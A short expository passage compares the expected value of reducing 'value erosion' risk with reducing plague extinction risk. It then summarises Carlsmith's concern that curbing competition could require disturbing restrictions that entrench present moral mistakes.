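Suppose the best reasonable effort would cut the chance of value erosion from 18 to 17.5 per cent, and that value erosion would destroy 95 per cent of the future's value. The effort would save, on average, a little under half a per cent of the future's value. Spending the same money to cut the chance of human extinction by plague from 2 to 1 per cent would save 1 per cent, about twice as much. Assadi expects value erosion to be less tractable than more immediate dangers, and any added risk of global tyranny would also count against the effort.

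Carlsmith also worries about the remedy. Some pessimists think that competition occurs wherever things vary and some last longer than others, so ending it would take totalitarian control over every part of life. He replies that people might need to limit only some kinds of competition, as they already do when they let shops undercut their rivals but forbid them to burn their rivals down. But he finds the restrictions that might be necessary disturbing, and fears that they could make today's moral mistakes permanent by protecting them from pressure to change.
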